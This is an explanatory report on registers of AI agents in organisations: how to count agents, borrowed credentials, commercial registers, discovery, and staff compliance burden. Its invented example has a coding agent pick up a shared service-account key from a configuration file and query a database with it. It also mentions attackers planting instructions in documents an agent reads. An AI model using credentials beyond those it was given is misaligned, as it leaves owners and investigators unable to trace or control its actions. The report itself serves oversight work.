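# Inventories of AI agents in organisations: the burden of registration, completeness, and finding agents that use borrowed identities

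## What an agent register is and whose identity an agent uses

An agent register is a list of the AI agents that an organisation runs. Each record describes one agent's purpose, what it may read or change, and the person who answers for it, called its owner. Organisations have long kept similar lists of laptops and software licences. An agent register is hard to keep complete because an employee can often start an agent in minutes without asking anyone, and many agents then work under somebody else's identity.

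For this purpose, an agent is software in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions and tools carry them out, whereas a chatbot only returns text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find agents on office computers, counts software as an agent if it reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line or a browser. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines meet all three conditions. The script matters for a register because it has no vendor or installer, so nobody can find it by searching a list of installed products.

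Other definitions of an agent cover different systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer. If two companies run the same systems, one that counts these as agents will have a longer list than one that does not.

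Engineers also use "registry" to mean a directory in which software can look up agents and what they can do. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five. An agent may appear in a public directory and still be missing from its own company's register. One of the five, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, overlaps with a company register. Companies use it to give agents their own identities, and it can supply some of the facts a register needs, but only about agents that someone has set up there.

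For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and experts in AI governance. Nearly all of them wanted a list showing which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex", one said. They also asked for a more detailed card on each agent, with its developer, a risk assessment, the tools and other agents it connects to, and evidence that it has no more access than its task requires. Both researchers work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Their ten interviews can show what practitioners ask for but not whether a register provides it.

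### A coding agent on a laptop

The name that appears in a log when an agent acts depends on the credential the agent uses. A credential proves an identity to a system. It can be a password, a key, a session (the state of being logged in) or a token. A token is a time-limited credential that a system issues and that identifies whose access it grants. Some credentials belong to service accounts, which are accounts for programs, not people. For example, a company might create a service account so that the program that produces its nightly sales report can read the database.

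In an invented but ordinary case, a developer installs a coding agent on her laptop and asks it why last week's sales report shows the wrong totals. The agent opens the company's code repository through her logged-in session and reads the code that builds the report. In a configuration file, it finds the key to the report's service account, which several programs share. It uses that key to query the database and finds the fault a few minutes later.

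The repository's log shows that the developer read forty files. The database's log shows that the report's service account ran a dozen queries late in the morning, many hours away from its usual run time. Neither log contains the agent's name, because the agent had no name of its own to give.

This is a borrowed-identity agent, meaning one that acts under a user's or another service's credentials, so that logs show that user or service. The alternative is delegation, in which the token identifies both the user and the agent acting for them. Under delegation, the repository could have recorded that the coding agent read those files on the developer's behalf.

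NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, describes both kinds of borrowing in the example. It reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, or run agents locally under their own accounts, because it is convenient. Long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get a prototype working, and people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Any person or program that holds such a key can use it, so the database in the example could not distinguish the agent from the report program by the credential alone. The post draws on public comments and conversations with people in the field, which is decent evidence that the pattern is widespread, but it gives no rate.

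Agents on laptops are particularly hard to keep on a list. NIST notes that local deployment makes a centrally managed store of agent identities difficult to maintain. A cloud platform can create an identity when it starts an agent. The agent the developer downloaded went through no such step, because she launched it under her own account, like any other program.

### What counts as one agent

Suppose the company now asks her to register the agent. She has it open in three windows. Two colleagues have copied her configuration and each run the agent in one window, and one of them has given his copy access to the production servers. Each of the five running copies has started two helper agents to run tests. How many records should the register contain?

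Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, separate several things that the word "agent" tends to run together. The model is the trained system. The agent proper is a configuration of it, with its instructions and the tools it may use. The workload is one running process, and a single configuration may run as thousands of these at once. They add delegated access, which is a permission that any of the others can carry and not a further thing to count. Applied to the invented case, their distinctions give quite different totals:

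| Unit of count | Number in the example |
|---|---|
| Model | 1 |
| Configured agent | 3 |
| Running instance, without helpers | 5 |
| Running instance, with helpers | 15 |

No fact about the software settles which row is right. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, illustrates this difficulty with a story set in 2030. An AI app offers to speed up someone's slow home internet connection, and the user taps "Yes". The agent behind the app makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other makers, and some of the agents involved no longer exist by the time investigators arrive. The article then distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law could penalise an agent directly.

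They think the law will eventually need both, because people cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. A company's register can do much of its job with thin identification, because every record names an owner. But the owner's name helps only if someone can trace an action to its record, and in the example the trail from the database leads to a service account instead.

Customers of Microsoft's Entra Agent ID must decide how many identities to create for their agents. In its documentation, Microsoft advises against a separate identity for each replica of the same agent, because the extra entries add work without improving auditing or access control. Three agents that share a retail system but have different jobs (store inventory, product comparison, supplier inventory) get three identities. A company may also create one per user or department where permissions or auditing boundaries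 differ, or where it wants to disable one without the others. Microsoft advises against creating one per meeting or document, but makes an exception for short-lived identities, which a coordinating agent creates for a single task and deletes afterwards.

This is a vendor's advice about its own product, and part of it reflects what the product's directory can handle, but the reasoning applies more widely. Two agents need separate records if they have different owners or different access, or if someone must be able to stop one while the other keeps running. By that rule, the developer's three windows are one agent and her colleagues' copies are two more. A register can list helpers under the agent that started them, as long as they get no access that it lacks. The logs should record the identity of each running instance, which still matters to investigators.

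Coverage is the share of agents in use that have a record in the register. An organisation has to state which unit it has picked, or readers can't interpret its coverage figure. If the only record in the example reads "coding agent, development team", coverage is complete when the unit is the product and one in three when it is the configured agent.

### Unregistered, unapproved, malicious

An unregistered agent has no record. An unapproved agent has not been permitted by anyone with the authority to do so. A malicious agent is being used by somebody to do harm. People easily confuse these terms, and the coding agent shows why they should be kept separate. If the company has bought licences for that product and told its developers to use it, the agent is approved but unregistered. If the security team had reviewed and refused it last month, it might have a record but be unapproved and still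 running. A registered, approved agent can still do harm if an attacker plants instructions in a document that it reads.

Security software normally searches for harmful behaviour, but an agent typically does what its user asked, with the user's rights. Canale and Soulis therefore argue that the relevant question is whether the tool is authorised, which depends on the tool and the organisation's policy. They are mainly concerned with well-meaning employees who want to get more done and may not know that a policy exists, and they expect these employees to account for most cases. They treat developers who write their own agents as a separate type, because these developers do not hide their agents, but the agents have no product name. The third type is a user who deliberately conceals an agent. Canale and Soulis doubt that software on a machine can find an agent hidden by someone who administers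 that machine.

Shadow IT is technology that people in an organisation use without the approval of its IT department. Examples include a spreadsheet that has grown into a booking system and a file-sharing account that a team signed up for on its own. Studies have long described well-meaning employees who use shadow IT, usually because their department needs a tool sooner than central IT can provide it. Canale and Soulis review research that followed 27 such systems after their discovery. Organisations phased them out, replaced them, or kept them under the management of either IT or the business unit. An organisation can do none of this until it finds the system. An unregistered agent is shadow IT only if it is also unapproved, but unregistered agents and shadow IT escape notice in the same way.

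Agents may also make shadow IT grow faster, because they write scripts and set up further tools as they work, and some of what they create calls a language model in turn. Canale and Soulis put this into a simple model. Let X be the stock of unapproved tools and scripts in a given month and A the number of employees using unapproved agents, each of whom adds ρ items a month. The organisation retires a share δ of the stock every month. A share φ of the stock is itself agentic, and each agentic item creates σ new ones a month. Then

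X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X + ρ · A

and the stock grows exponentially once σφ exceeds δ, that is, once agentic items reproduce faster than the organisation retires them. With the values they chose for illustration, retiring 5% a month lets the stock grow without limit. Retiring 15% a month holds it at ten items per employee, which is still ten times the level without agents.

They know of no measurement of σ, and growth without limit follows from how they built the equation, so the model is not a forecast. It does highlight that δ depends partly on finding things, since an organisation cannot deliberately retire what it has not found.

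### What a register is for

Government bodies have begun to ask for the kind of knowledge a register provides. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries tell organisations to make sure they can continually see what their agents are doing. Booth and colleagues, whose project is run by NIST's NCCoE, want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to specific users, and record each agent's actions under that agent's identity. The project has not yet produced its planned practice guide, and its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments.

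Inside an organisation, the first use of a register is to establish who answers for an agent's actions. Suppose one of the forty files that the coding agent read turns up outside the company. The access is logged under the developer's name, but she can truthfully say she never opened the file. A register entry listing her as the agent's owner does not prove what happened, but anyone investigating can see from it that an agent was working under her account and that she is the person to ask about it.

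A register also helps to limit access. Agents in companies usually run with the access of whoever created them, and a practitioner in healthcare told Elsayed and Jones how this can expose patient records. An employee with access to the records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who has no such access, and the colleague can then reach the records through the agent. Each employee's permissions look correct when a reviewer checks them one by one. The problem is visible only in a record that lists both what the agent can reach and who can use it.

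During an incident, an agent register mainly saves time. If one of the morning's queries had damaged a table of orders, the engineer on duty would have seen the report's service account in the log and called the team behind the report, who knew nothing about the query. A register entry has to list the credentials an agent uses as well as its owner to shorten that search, and the developer may not know that her agent picked up a shared key.

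Whose identity an agent uses also affects how it can be switched off. The practitioners in the interviews feared agents that keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them. Switching off agents with their own identities can be simple. Microsoft's documentation for Entra Agent ID says that many identities can be created from one template, and that disabling the template prevents all of them from signing in. The coding agent has no identity of its own to disable. To cut it off without going to the laptop, someone can suspend the developer's account and change the shared key. Suspending the account locks the developer out of her own work, and changing the key stops the nightly report and every other program that uses the key.

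## How records are made, kept current and removed

The developer with the coding agent could fill in part of its record from memory, because she knows why she installed it and which colleagues copied her configuration. She probably does not know which version of the model the agent called this morning, or that it found the key to the report's service account in a configuration file. Software could look up the model version and might detect the key, but it could not determine what the agent is for.

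### What a record contains

Eight fields cover most of what people look up in a register. The MCP servers mentioned in the table are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard.

| Field | What software can fill in | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The account that created the agent | Who answers for it now |
| Purpose | Any description the builder typed | What the agent is for, and what it should not do |
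| Model | Name and version, if the hosting platform sets them | Whether the model suits the task |
| Tools | Connections and MCP servers in its configuration | Whether the task needs each one |
| Data | What its permissions let it reach | How sensitive that data is |
| Credentials | Any identity the platform issued to it | Keys and logins it borrows from elsewhere |
| Status | Whether it exists, is on and has run lately | Whether anyone approved it and still needs it |
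| Review date | A reminder when the date arrives | The review itself |

Software can easily record the wrong owner. It can copy the name of whoever created the agent, but that person may have built it for another team or changed jobs since. The credentials field may be incomplete, because a platform can list the identity it issued to an agent but not a key the agent found in a file on somebody's laptop.

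The practitioners whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted a short list of agents and a longer card on each, with more than these eight fields. The card would describe the agent's inputs and outputs, the behaviour its builder expects, and how independently it works, so that a company can supervise the more independent agents more closely. It would also help staff tell the authoritative version of an agent from somebody's experiment. One practitioner asked for a clickable map that leads from an agent to the agents it connects to, and then to whatever those connect to. The list would also show chief information officers how many agents their staff had built and at what risk.

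Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. Of these, 80.2% rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails the same way. The answers they report concern what would make an executive trust an agent's decisions. None concerns an inventory, so their case for an inventory is based on the ten interviews. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI and thank its governance experts for their insights, so it is unclear how far the findings reflect views from inside the company.

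To keep the cards accurate, they propose that governance software generate them, taking permissions and design details from the platforms where agents run and performance figures from testing tools. This would fill much of the table's middle column. Somebody would still have to decide what an agent's task requires before judging whether it has more access than it needs.

"Agent card" also has a technical meaning. Singh and colleagues describe the card in the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard for communication between agents, as a file that declares an agent's skills and how callers can authenticate. Agent records in the register sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, contain a card of this type. According to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, the service checks each card against the protocol's schema. This check can catch a missing field, but it cannot establish that the agent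 works as its card describes. A company whose register held only A2A cards would know how to call its agents but might not know who is responsible for them.

### Four routes into a register

The simplest way to register an agent is for its builder to fill in a form. Okta, whose software manages logins for companies, offers one for agents that a company has built itself. The form, described in Okta's *Add AI agents manually*, has fields for a name, a description and, if the agent came from another company's platform, the platform's name and the agent's identifier there, which prevents duplicates. The person registering the agent also chooses how it will prove its identity to Okta. An agent can be registered without an owner, although Okta recommends naming at least two so that the agent always has one.

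Forms take effort, and they capture only what the builder knows on the day, so the developer's would leave out the shared key.

A company can instead require approval before deployment. In the AWS workflow, a publisher submits a record and a curator checks it against the company's standards for security, compliance and quality. AWS designed this check to keep rejected records out of the results when people and agents search the register, but nothing in the workflow stops an agent from running if its record is rejected. An administrator can also turn on auto-approval, which moves each submitted record straight to "approved", so an approved record may not have been reviewed by anyone.

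A gate can force registration only by withholding something the agent needs, such as hosting, network access or a credential. This can work for a customer-service agent that needs its own account to reach the order database, but not for a coding agent that gets everything it needs from the developer's own session.

A platform that hosts agents can register each one automatically when it is created. When somebody builds an agent in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents, Microsoft gives it an identity and lists it in the customer's register within seconds. Changes to the agent's name, description or connectors (its links to other services) update the entry automatically. The agent starts as "active", already approved under the company's platform-wide policies. If this works as Microsoft describes, the register covers nearly every agent on that platform without anyone filling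 in a form, but this method doesn't record agents that run elsewhere.

The last route starts from evidence that a system is already running. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trust OS*, describe a design that uses traces. A trace is a log of one run of an AI application, showing which program called which model and what it did beforehand. Developers often send traces to monitoring services such as LangSmith or Datadog to help them fix faults. In the design, a program repeats these steps on a schedule:

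1. It connects to the monitoring services with read-only credentials and fetches details of recent traces, without the prompts or answers.
2. It takes the identifier of the system behind each trace and looks for a matching record in the register.
3. If it finds no match, it creates a record, marks it as automatically discovered and sets its status to "pending review".
4. It flags the record for somebody to assign an owner and a risk level, and gives the administrator a task to review it.
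5. It logs the scan, whether or not it found anything.

The design sensibly leaves the choice of owner to a person, but a new record has no owner until someone makes that choice. Matching by identifier can also miscount systems, because a renamed system would get a second record and two systems that share an identifier would get only one.

A more serious limit is that a system leaves a trace only if somebody has connected it to one of the monitoring services. The developer's coding agent would not appear unless she had connected it. Systems that send no data can remain unknown, so relying on such data does not eliminate "the category of unknown AI systems", although Bandara and colleagues claim that it does.

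The test by Bandara and colleagues does not demonstrate the matching step either. On 6 April 2026, they ran the software once on a single workspace, belonging to a firm they call Acme Financial Services. It found one undeclared system, a custom classification model in production with no owner, by scanning Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models, where it was one of four active models. A separate scan of 2,847 traces found personal data in the logs and a model reference with no fixed version, but they report no unregistered system from it. They also do not report that the classification model ran a loop or used tools as an agent does. With one workspace and no independent count of the systems in it, the test cannot show what share of unregistered systems the design would find.

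### What the commercial registers cover

Microsoft (2025) claimed when it announced Agent 365, its product for managing agents, that IT leaders could track "every agent being used, built, or brought into the organization". The product's register uses several of the routes above, and its coverage depends on where an agent runs. The table compares it with the registers from AWS and Okta.

| Register | Adds automatically | Takes from other platforms | Leaves to a person |
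|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Agents built in Copilot Studio and Foundry | Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce, Databricks Genie | Setting up each connection and starting each import |
| AWS Agent Registry | Runtimes and gateways in its AgentCore service | Records that someone enters by hand or from a web address | Owner, purpose, and a readable name |
| Okta | Agents imported from supported platforms | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, DataRobot, Workday, Microsoft, Glean, LangSmith | Custom-built agents, and owners for those added by form |

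Microsoft's coverage is best on its own platforms. Agents built in Foundry, its platform for developers, also appear in the register when they are created, and Microsoft lists their name, description, tools and identity. For a Copilot Studio agent, the register shows the creator's email address, the connectors, the dates of creation and last change, and the data policies that apply. The documented fields for these agents do not include the model or a review date.

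Even within Microsoft's products, an agent can have an identity in one directory without having an entry in the register. Companies make agent identities from a template called a blueprint, and Microsoft tells customers whose blueprint is missing that they have to register it separately so that administrators can find it.

Microsoft's registry sync feature imports records of agents on other companies' platforms. Microsoft documented it as a preview and planned a general release for July (Microsoft, 2026). An administrator connects each platform by entering credentials and a region, then presses a button to import the agents. Scheduled imports were due in a later release, so in the preview an imported record was only as current as the last manual import. The administrator also has to know where the agents are, so registry sync will miss those in an Amazon account that a team has opened without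 central IT's knowledge.

The connection to Amazon Bedrock requires permission to run and delete agents as well as list them, and the connection to Vertex AI also includes permission to delete. These permissions would be useful in an emergency, but an attacker who stole a connection's key could use them too.

AWS (2026) made its register generally available on 31 August in five of its Regions (geographic groups of data centres), with a new feature that detects agents across all of a company's AWS accounts. The feature detects AgentCore runtimes, which host agents, and AgentCore gateways, which connect them to tools, but it does not detect agents outside AgentCore. It works in one Region at a time, so a company needs a separate register in each Region it uses.

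AWS names each automatic record using the account number, the Region and a resource identifier, and ignores the name the team gave the agent. The record also holds the address for calling the agent, its protocol, some details of how callers log in, and a link to the original resource. It does not include the agent's owner, purpose or model, or a list of its data. AWS also labels every runtime as an agent, even one that only offers tools to other agents, because its software cannot distinguish the two. Counting these records without correcting the labels may therefore overstate the number of agents. If the owner is unknown, whoever manages the account shown in the record can probably say which team built the agent.

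Okta imports agent records from six sources but hosts none of the agents itself, so its register depends on links to the platforms that do. Okta says that security teams can onboard "all your agents into one registry", but Okta's *Add and register AI agents* directs users to the manual form for custom-built agents. Techzine describes another Okta feature that detects when employees link agents to company applications.

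Oracle has announced a marketplace inside its Fusion business applications where customers can obtain and deploy agents that its partners built. This helps a company acquire agents, which is different from keeping a list of the agents it runs.

In April, The AI Economy's *AWS Unveils Agent Registry to Bring Order to Enterprise AI Sprawl* predicted that companies would run several of these products at once, because each addresses a different layer, such as identity or compliance. If they do, adding the registers' totals will count some agents twice. The overlap is hard to predict even for agents on Amazon's cloud. The permissions Microsoft requires for its Bedrock connection do not mention AgentCore, the only service AWS's automatic detection covers, so the two registers may well list different Amazon agents. A company that merges them needs an identifier that is kept when records are imported,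 such as the link to the original resource that AWS stores in each automatically created record.

### How records go out of date

A record can go out of date and still look complete. When an agent's owner leaves the company, for example, the owner field still contains a name. Software can compare the owners in the register with the current staff list every night and flag mismatches, but it cannot choose a successor who understands the agent. Microsoft lets administrators transfer a Copilot Studio agent to a new owner, who gains full control while the previous owner loses access. Okta advises naming two owners, which gives the company somebody to ask until a new owner takes over.

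Changes in access are harder to notice. Microsoft updates a Copilot Studio agent's entry when its builder adds a connector, and rechecks the company's data policies. AWS refreshes a record it created automatically if the agent's protocol, address or type of login changes, but the record omits the settings that specify which clients may call the agent and with what scope, so a team could open an agent to many more callers without changing its record. The version number can also be out of date, because AWS copies it when it first detects the agent and never updates it.

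Approval can slow corrections down. InfoQ (2026) reported that during the AWS preview, updating any record sent it back to draft, so someone had to submit and approve it again. In the released version, AWS keeps the last approved text of automatic records visible while a curator reviews the new text. The record no longer disappears from search, but anyone who looks it up may read an outdated description until the review is done.

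Sometimes the register itself changes. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* warned customers that Microsoft would stop supporting an older interface for registering agents on 15 June 2026. The replacement became available on 1 May, giving customers about six weeks to move. Agents registered only through the old interface would stop working unless customers registered them again, and a company needed a reliable list of its agents to know which ones this affected.

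It is harder to notice when an idle agent is no longer needed. An agent that nobody has used for months may still have its permissions, and an attacker can use those as easily as the agent could. AWS removes an automatic record when someone deletes the underlying resource, but not when the resource goes unused. Microsoft gives administrators usage data that can reveal an idle agent. Low usage on its own is weak evidence that an agent is no longer needed, because some agents, such as one that prepares the annual accounts, may run for only one month a year. A review date addresses this by requiring the owner to confirm that the agent is still needed. If the owner doesn't respond, the agent is suspended by default.

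### Removing agents and their records

Removing a record and stopping an agent are separate actions, and registers handle them differently. In AWS's *Curating the registry*, curators deprecate a record once the company has decommissioned or replaced the resource. Deprecation takes the record out of search. If a curator deprecates an automatic record too early, AWS stops updating the record, but the agent may keep running and changing. In Microsoft's register, an administrator can block an agent, which stops everyone in the organisation from using it but keeps its record. The block can be reversed. Deletion permanently removes the agent, its identity and its record.

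Blocking an agent before deleting it is safer, because if the agent turns out to support something important, somebody will complain and the administrator can switch it back on. Neither step is enough for an agent that uses a borrowed identity, because deleting its record, or even the program, leaves the credentials it used unchanged. If the record does not list a shared key, nobody will have a reason to change that key.

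Deleting an agent's record can hinder later investigations. If a leak came to light six months after the agent's removal, an investigator would need that record. Microsoft removes the register entry after deletion but keeps past activity data. AWS removes all the automatically created records from an account when the account leaves the organisation, for example after the sale of a subsidiary, even though its agents may still be running. A company that expects to investigate old incidents should keep its own copy of each record, with an end date.

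### When unapproved tools outpace retirement

These procedures apply only to agents that somebody has found. Canale and Soulis model the growth of the unapproved tools and scripts that remain. In the simplest version, which leaves out agents, N employees each acquire κ unapproved tools a month, and the organisation retires a share δ of the stock S every month. The stock stops changing when additions equal retirements (κN = δS), so it settles at S = κN/δ.

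Once all N employees use agents, each adds ρ items a month, and the existing stock X reproduces at the rate σφ. The change over a month is then

X(next month) − X = ρN − (δ − σφ) · X

If the organisation retires items faster than they reproduce (δ > σφ), the stock settles at X = ρN/(δ − σφ), where the right-hand side is zero. If the two rates are equal, the last term disappears and the stock grows by ρN every month. If reproduction is faster, the last term adds to the stock, so growth becomes exponential.

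In the illustrative case, each user creates 0.5 items a month and 15% of items are retired each month. If the total settles at ten items per employee, the reproduction rate σφ must be 0.10, since 0.5/(0.15 − 0.10) = 10. The rate would be 0.10 if, for example, a fifth of all items were agentic and each of those created a new item every two months.

The figures below come from the same equation, assuming for simplicity that all employees use agents from the start and that the stock begins at zero. Canale and Soulis model adoption as gradual, which delays the growth in both columns.

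| Months elapsed | Items per employee, retiring 5% a month | Items per employee, retiring 15% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 24 | 22 | 7.1 |
| 60 | 177 | 9.5 |

After a year, the two cases differ by less than a factor of two, so an organisation that counted its unapproved tools only once could not easily tell which case it was in. The level at which the stock settles is also very sensitive near the threshold. Retiring 12% a month instead of 15% raises it from 10 items per employee to 25. The organisation would have to retire 60% of the stock every month to return to one item per employee, the level the model gives without agents. Canale and Soulis conclude that it would also need to slow creation by offering approved alternatives, restricting what agents can install, and setting a policy on automated scripts.

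The retirement rate includes items that people abandon, which nobody has to find. Suppose staff abandon 5% of the stock each month and the organisation knows about half of the stock. To reach a total of 15%, it must retire a fifth of the items it knows about every month. If it knows about only a quarter of the stock, it must retire two fifths of the items it knows about. The model also counts an abandoned script as gone, although the script may still contain a working key.

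Canale and Soulis did not fit any of these values to data and do not claim that any organisation is above the threshold. They note that a real organisation would run into limits the model omits, such as its computing budget, its employees' attention and the supply of useful tasks. To estimate the unmeasured σ, someone would have to record whether each new script was requested by a person or created unprompted by another script.

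## What registration costs staff and how they respond

The easiest way for an organisation to find out about an agent is for the person who runs it to report it. How many people do so depends partly on the registration burden, which consists of the time spent filling in the form and updating the record, the wait for approval, and the risk of refusal or blame.

### The parts of the burden

Suppose the company asks the developer from the earlier example to complete a two-hour form for her coding agent. She would spend most of that time finding out which model version the agent calls, which repositories her session can open, and whether any of them contain personal data.

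An employee can lose more time waiting for approval than filling in the registration form. If an agent would save her three hours a week and approval takes two weeks, she loses six hours. She could have started the agent immediately without approval, so the whole delay comes from following the procedure.

The registration must be updated for as long as the agent runs. If she changes the agent's tools or access once a month and takes 15 minutes to record each change, updates take three hours a year, which is longer than the form took. She can avoid most of this work by writing a description vague enough to stay accurate after almost any change, such as "Helps with development tasks".

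The risk of refusal matters most for an agent that somebody already relies on. If a developer registers an agent she already uses, a reviewer may tell her to remove it or ask who allowed it to query a production database. The record also names her as the owner, so investigators will come to her first if the agent causes damage. These risks grow with the agent's access. Few people would hesitate to declare an agent that summarises public web pages, but the owner of one that has a shared database key has a good reason not to declare it.

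The owner gets very little in return for all this. The register is used mostly by other people, such as the engineer on duty who wants to know whose agent ran a query, or the security team deciding which keys to change. If there is a one-in-fifty chance each year of an incident involving the agent, and a good record would then save the engineer eight hours, the expected saving is about ten minutes a year, all of it for the engineer. Counting only time, a five-minute form saves more than it takes within a year, while a two-hour form needs more than twelve years. A record may also prevent harm worth far more than these hours, but the owner does not receive that benefit either.

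### What studies of security rules found

Researchers studied this mismatch in other security tasks long before companies had agents. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits they expected for themselves and those they perceived for the organisation. The researchers proposed that organisations treat employees' willingness to comply as a budget that managers can overspend.

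Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarises this work, lists delay, having to restart a task, and the risk of sanctions among the burdens. She notes that the perceived burden affects people's decisions more than the measurable one, and that it builds up across tasks. Her examples include spending half an hour a day logging in, and having to create four passwords a year for systems that people use once or twice. An employee who already carries that load may ignore even a five-minute form. A quarterly review of an agent that runs once a year would repeat the mistake of the four passwords, because staff would have to review the agent more often than it runs.

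The budget idea probably applies more strongly to agents than to passwords, because one person can build many agents. Registering ten agents at two hours each takes half a working week. But 17 interviews can show only what people consider when they decide, not how many minutes of form-filling an employee will tolerate.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, describe in more detail what people do when a rule is too burdensome. They analysed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with staff of one multinational company in the United States and Britain. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it, but many still broke the rules.

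| What participants described | Participants (of 118) |
|---|---|
| Security measures that blocked their main task | 53 |
| Secure behaviour that slowed their work | 47 |
| Unofficial practices to get past a block | 43 |
| Own solutions because IT support or access set-up was slow | 38 |
| Complying because it cost little or came with another process | 19 |
| Using a colleague's account because setting up access took too long | 13 |

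When people broke a rule, they often added a safeguard of their own. One participant had no encrypted memory stick, so he copied files with an ordinary one and then deleted them from it. Kirlappos and his colleagues call such measures "shadow security". They warn that employees may misjudge how much protection these measures give, since an attacker can sometimes recover deleted files from a memory stick.

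Thirteen people used colleagues' accounts. One participant described a new team member who logged in as other people for about four months and got his own access when he was already going to leave. Likewise, a company that takes weeks to issue an agent its own credential can expect developers to lend it theirs, and agents with borrowed identities are the hardest to find.

Among the 19 who complied because it was easy, one worked in an office that was introducing shared desks. Staff there would clear away their papers every evening because they could not know who would sit at the desk the next day. Registration could be similarly easy if it were part of something people already do, such as requesting an account. The interviews also show that an organisation can lose goodwill by appearing to ignore staff. Eight participants said that the security problems they reported seemed to go unnoticed.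 Someone who registers an agent and hears nothing for a month may reasonably not register the next one.

These counts are not rates for companies in general, because the participants all worked for one employer, volunteered through its newsletter and received about $40. The interviewers asked about policies without encouraging participants to confess to workarounds, so some who mentioned none may still have used them. Registration also differs from most of the rules the participants discussed. An employee who skips encryption can protect a file in some other way, but a private substitute for a register entry does not help the engineer on duty. The closest equivalent to shadow security would be a team's own spreadsheet of its agents. A company that finds one should import it before asking the team to fill in any forms.

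Research on shadow IT suggests the same on a larger scale. Canale and Soulis cite a systematic review of 107 studies, which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have. They add that cloud services and consumer apps have made unofficial tools easy to obtain. Most of this research is about employees adopting tools that somebody else made, which they do only occasionally, whereas someone who builds a new agent every week would have a registration form to fill in every week.

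### Employees who hide their use of AI

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey on the subject, covering 48,340 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran it online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with part of the funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Of employees who used AI, 44% said they had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies or guidelines, and 61% said they had avoided revealing that they used it.

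These figures cover only employees who use AI at work, though people sometimes quote them as if they applied to all 48,000 respondents. The survey included 32,352 employees, 27% of whom said they never used AI at work. If all the others answered these questions, the 44% corresponds to about a third of all employees surveyed, and the 61% to a little under half. Of the 44 percentage points, 13 come from people who said they broke the rules "rarely" and 31 from people who chose "sometimes" or more often.

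Staff may avoid disclosing an agent even when using it breaks no rule, because they want credit for the work or fear seeming replaceable. Canale and Soulis cite a 2024 study by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks. If agents follow the same pattern, staff may most want to conceal the agents that do the most valuable work. An agent register would show a manager how much of an employee's work an agent does, so a promise not to punish rule-breaking would not remove the fear of seeming replaceable.

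Other employees simply do not know the rules, and a shorter form does not help those who have never heard of the register. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 56% of employees who used AI had done so without knowing whether it was allowed, and only two in five employees said that their organisation had a policy on generative AI. In the shadow-security interviews, 62 of the 118 people complained that the company did not communicate enough about security.

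The survey also casts some doubt on bans and training as remedies. In organisations that had banned generative AI, 67% of employees reported putting sensitive information into public AI tools, compared with 56% in organisations with a policy guiding its use and 33% in those with no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may not work, but a company may also impose a ban after finding such uploads, as Samsung did in 2023, according to Canale and Soulis. Employees with AI training reported more inappropriate or complacent use than those without (63% against 46%), even after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. This does not show that training causes misuse, but it gives a company little reason to expect that training alone will make its register complete.

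All these figures are self-reported. Gillespie and colleagues think the true rates may be higher, because people tend to understate behaviour that reflects badly on them. The survey covered AI tools in general and took place before agents like the developer's became common at work, so nobody can infer directly from it what share of agents will stay unregistered.

### What to expect when the burden is high

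The simplest response is not to register, and this is often not a deliberate choice. A developer may plan to register an agent once it works properly, but come to depend on it before then. The person who runs the register sees no difference between a team that has postponed ten registrations and a team without agents.

Some staff who have to register an agent will submit as little as possible. An employee can copy a colleague's approved record and change the name. The copy will probably pass because a reviewer has already accepted the same wording, but it may list permissions the second agent does not have or omit ones it does. Identical text in many records is a warning sign but not proof, because agents built from one template may really be alike.

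If staff describe an agent as a script, it falls outside the register's scope. Someone may do this to avoid the form, but it can also be an honest mistake, since some home-made agents are short scripts. Asking "Is this an agent?" makes both more likely. It would be better to ask whether a language model chooses what the program does next, and whether the program can change anything without a person's approval.

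Requiring a form for every agent also encourages people to put many agents into one record, even if their access differs. In the earlier example, a single record for the development team's coding agents would have saved the team two forms, but it would have hidden the one copy that can reach the production servers.

Some employees will move their work to personal accounts or devices, where the company has no logs and cannot suspend access. Many already use chatbots this way, and most employees in the 2025 survey used free public AI tools instead of their employer's. A demanding register may therefore move company data onto systems the company cannot monitor, even while its own systems look more orderly.

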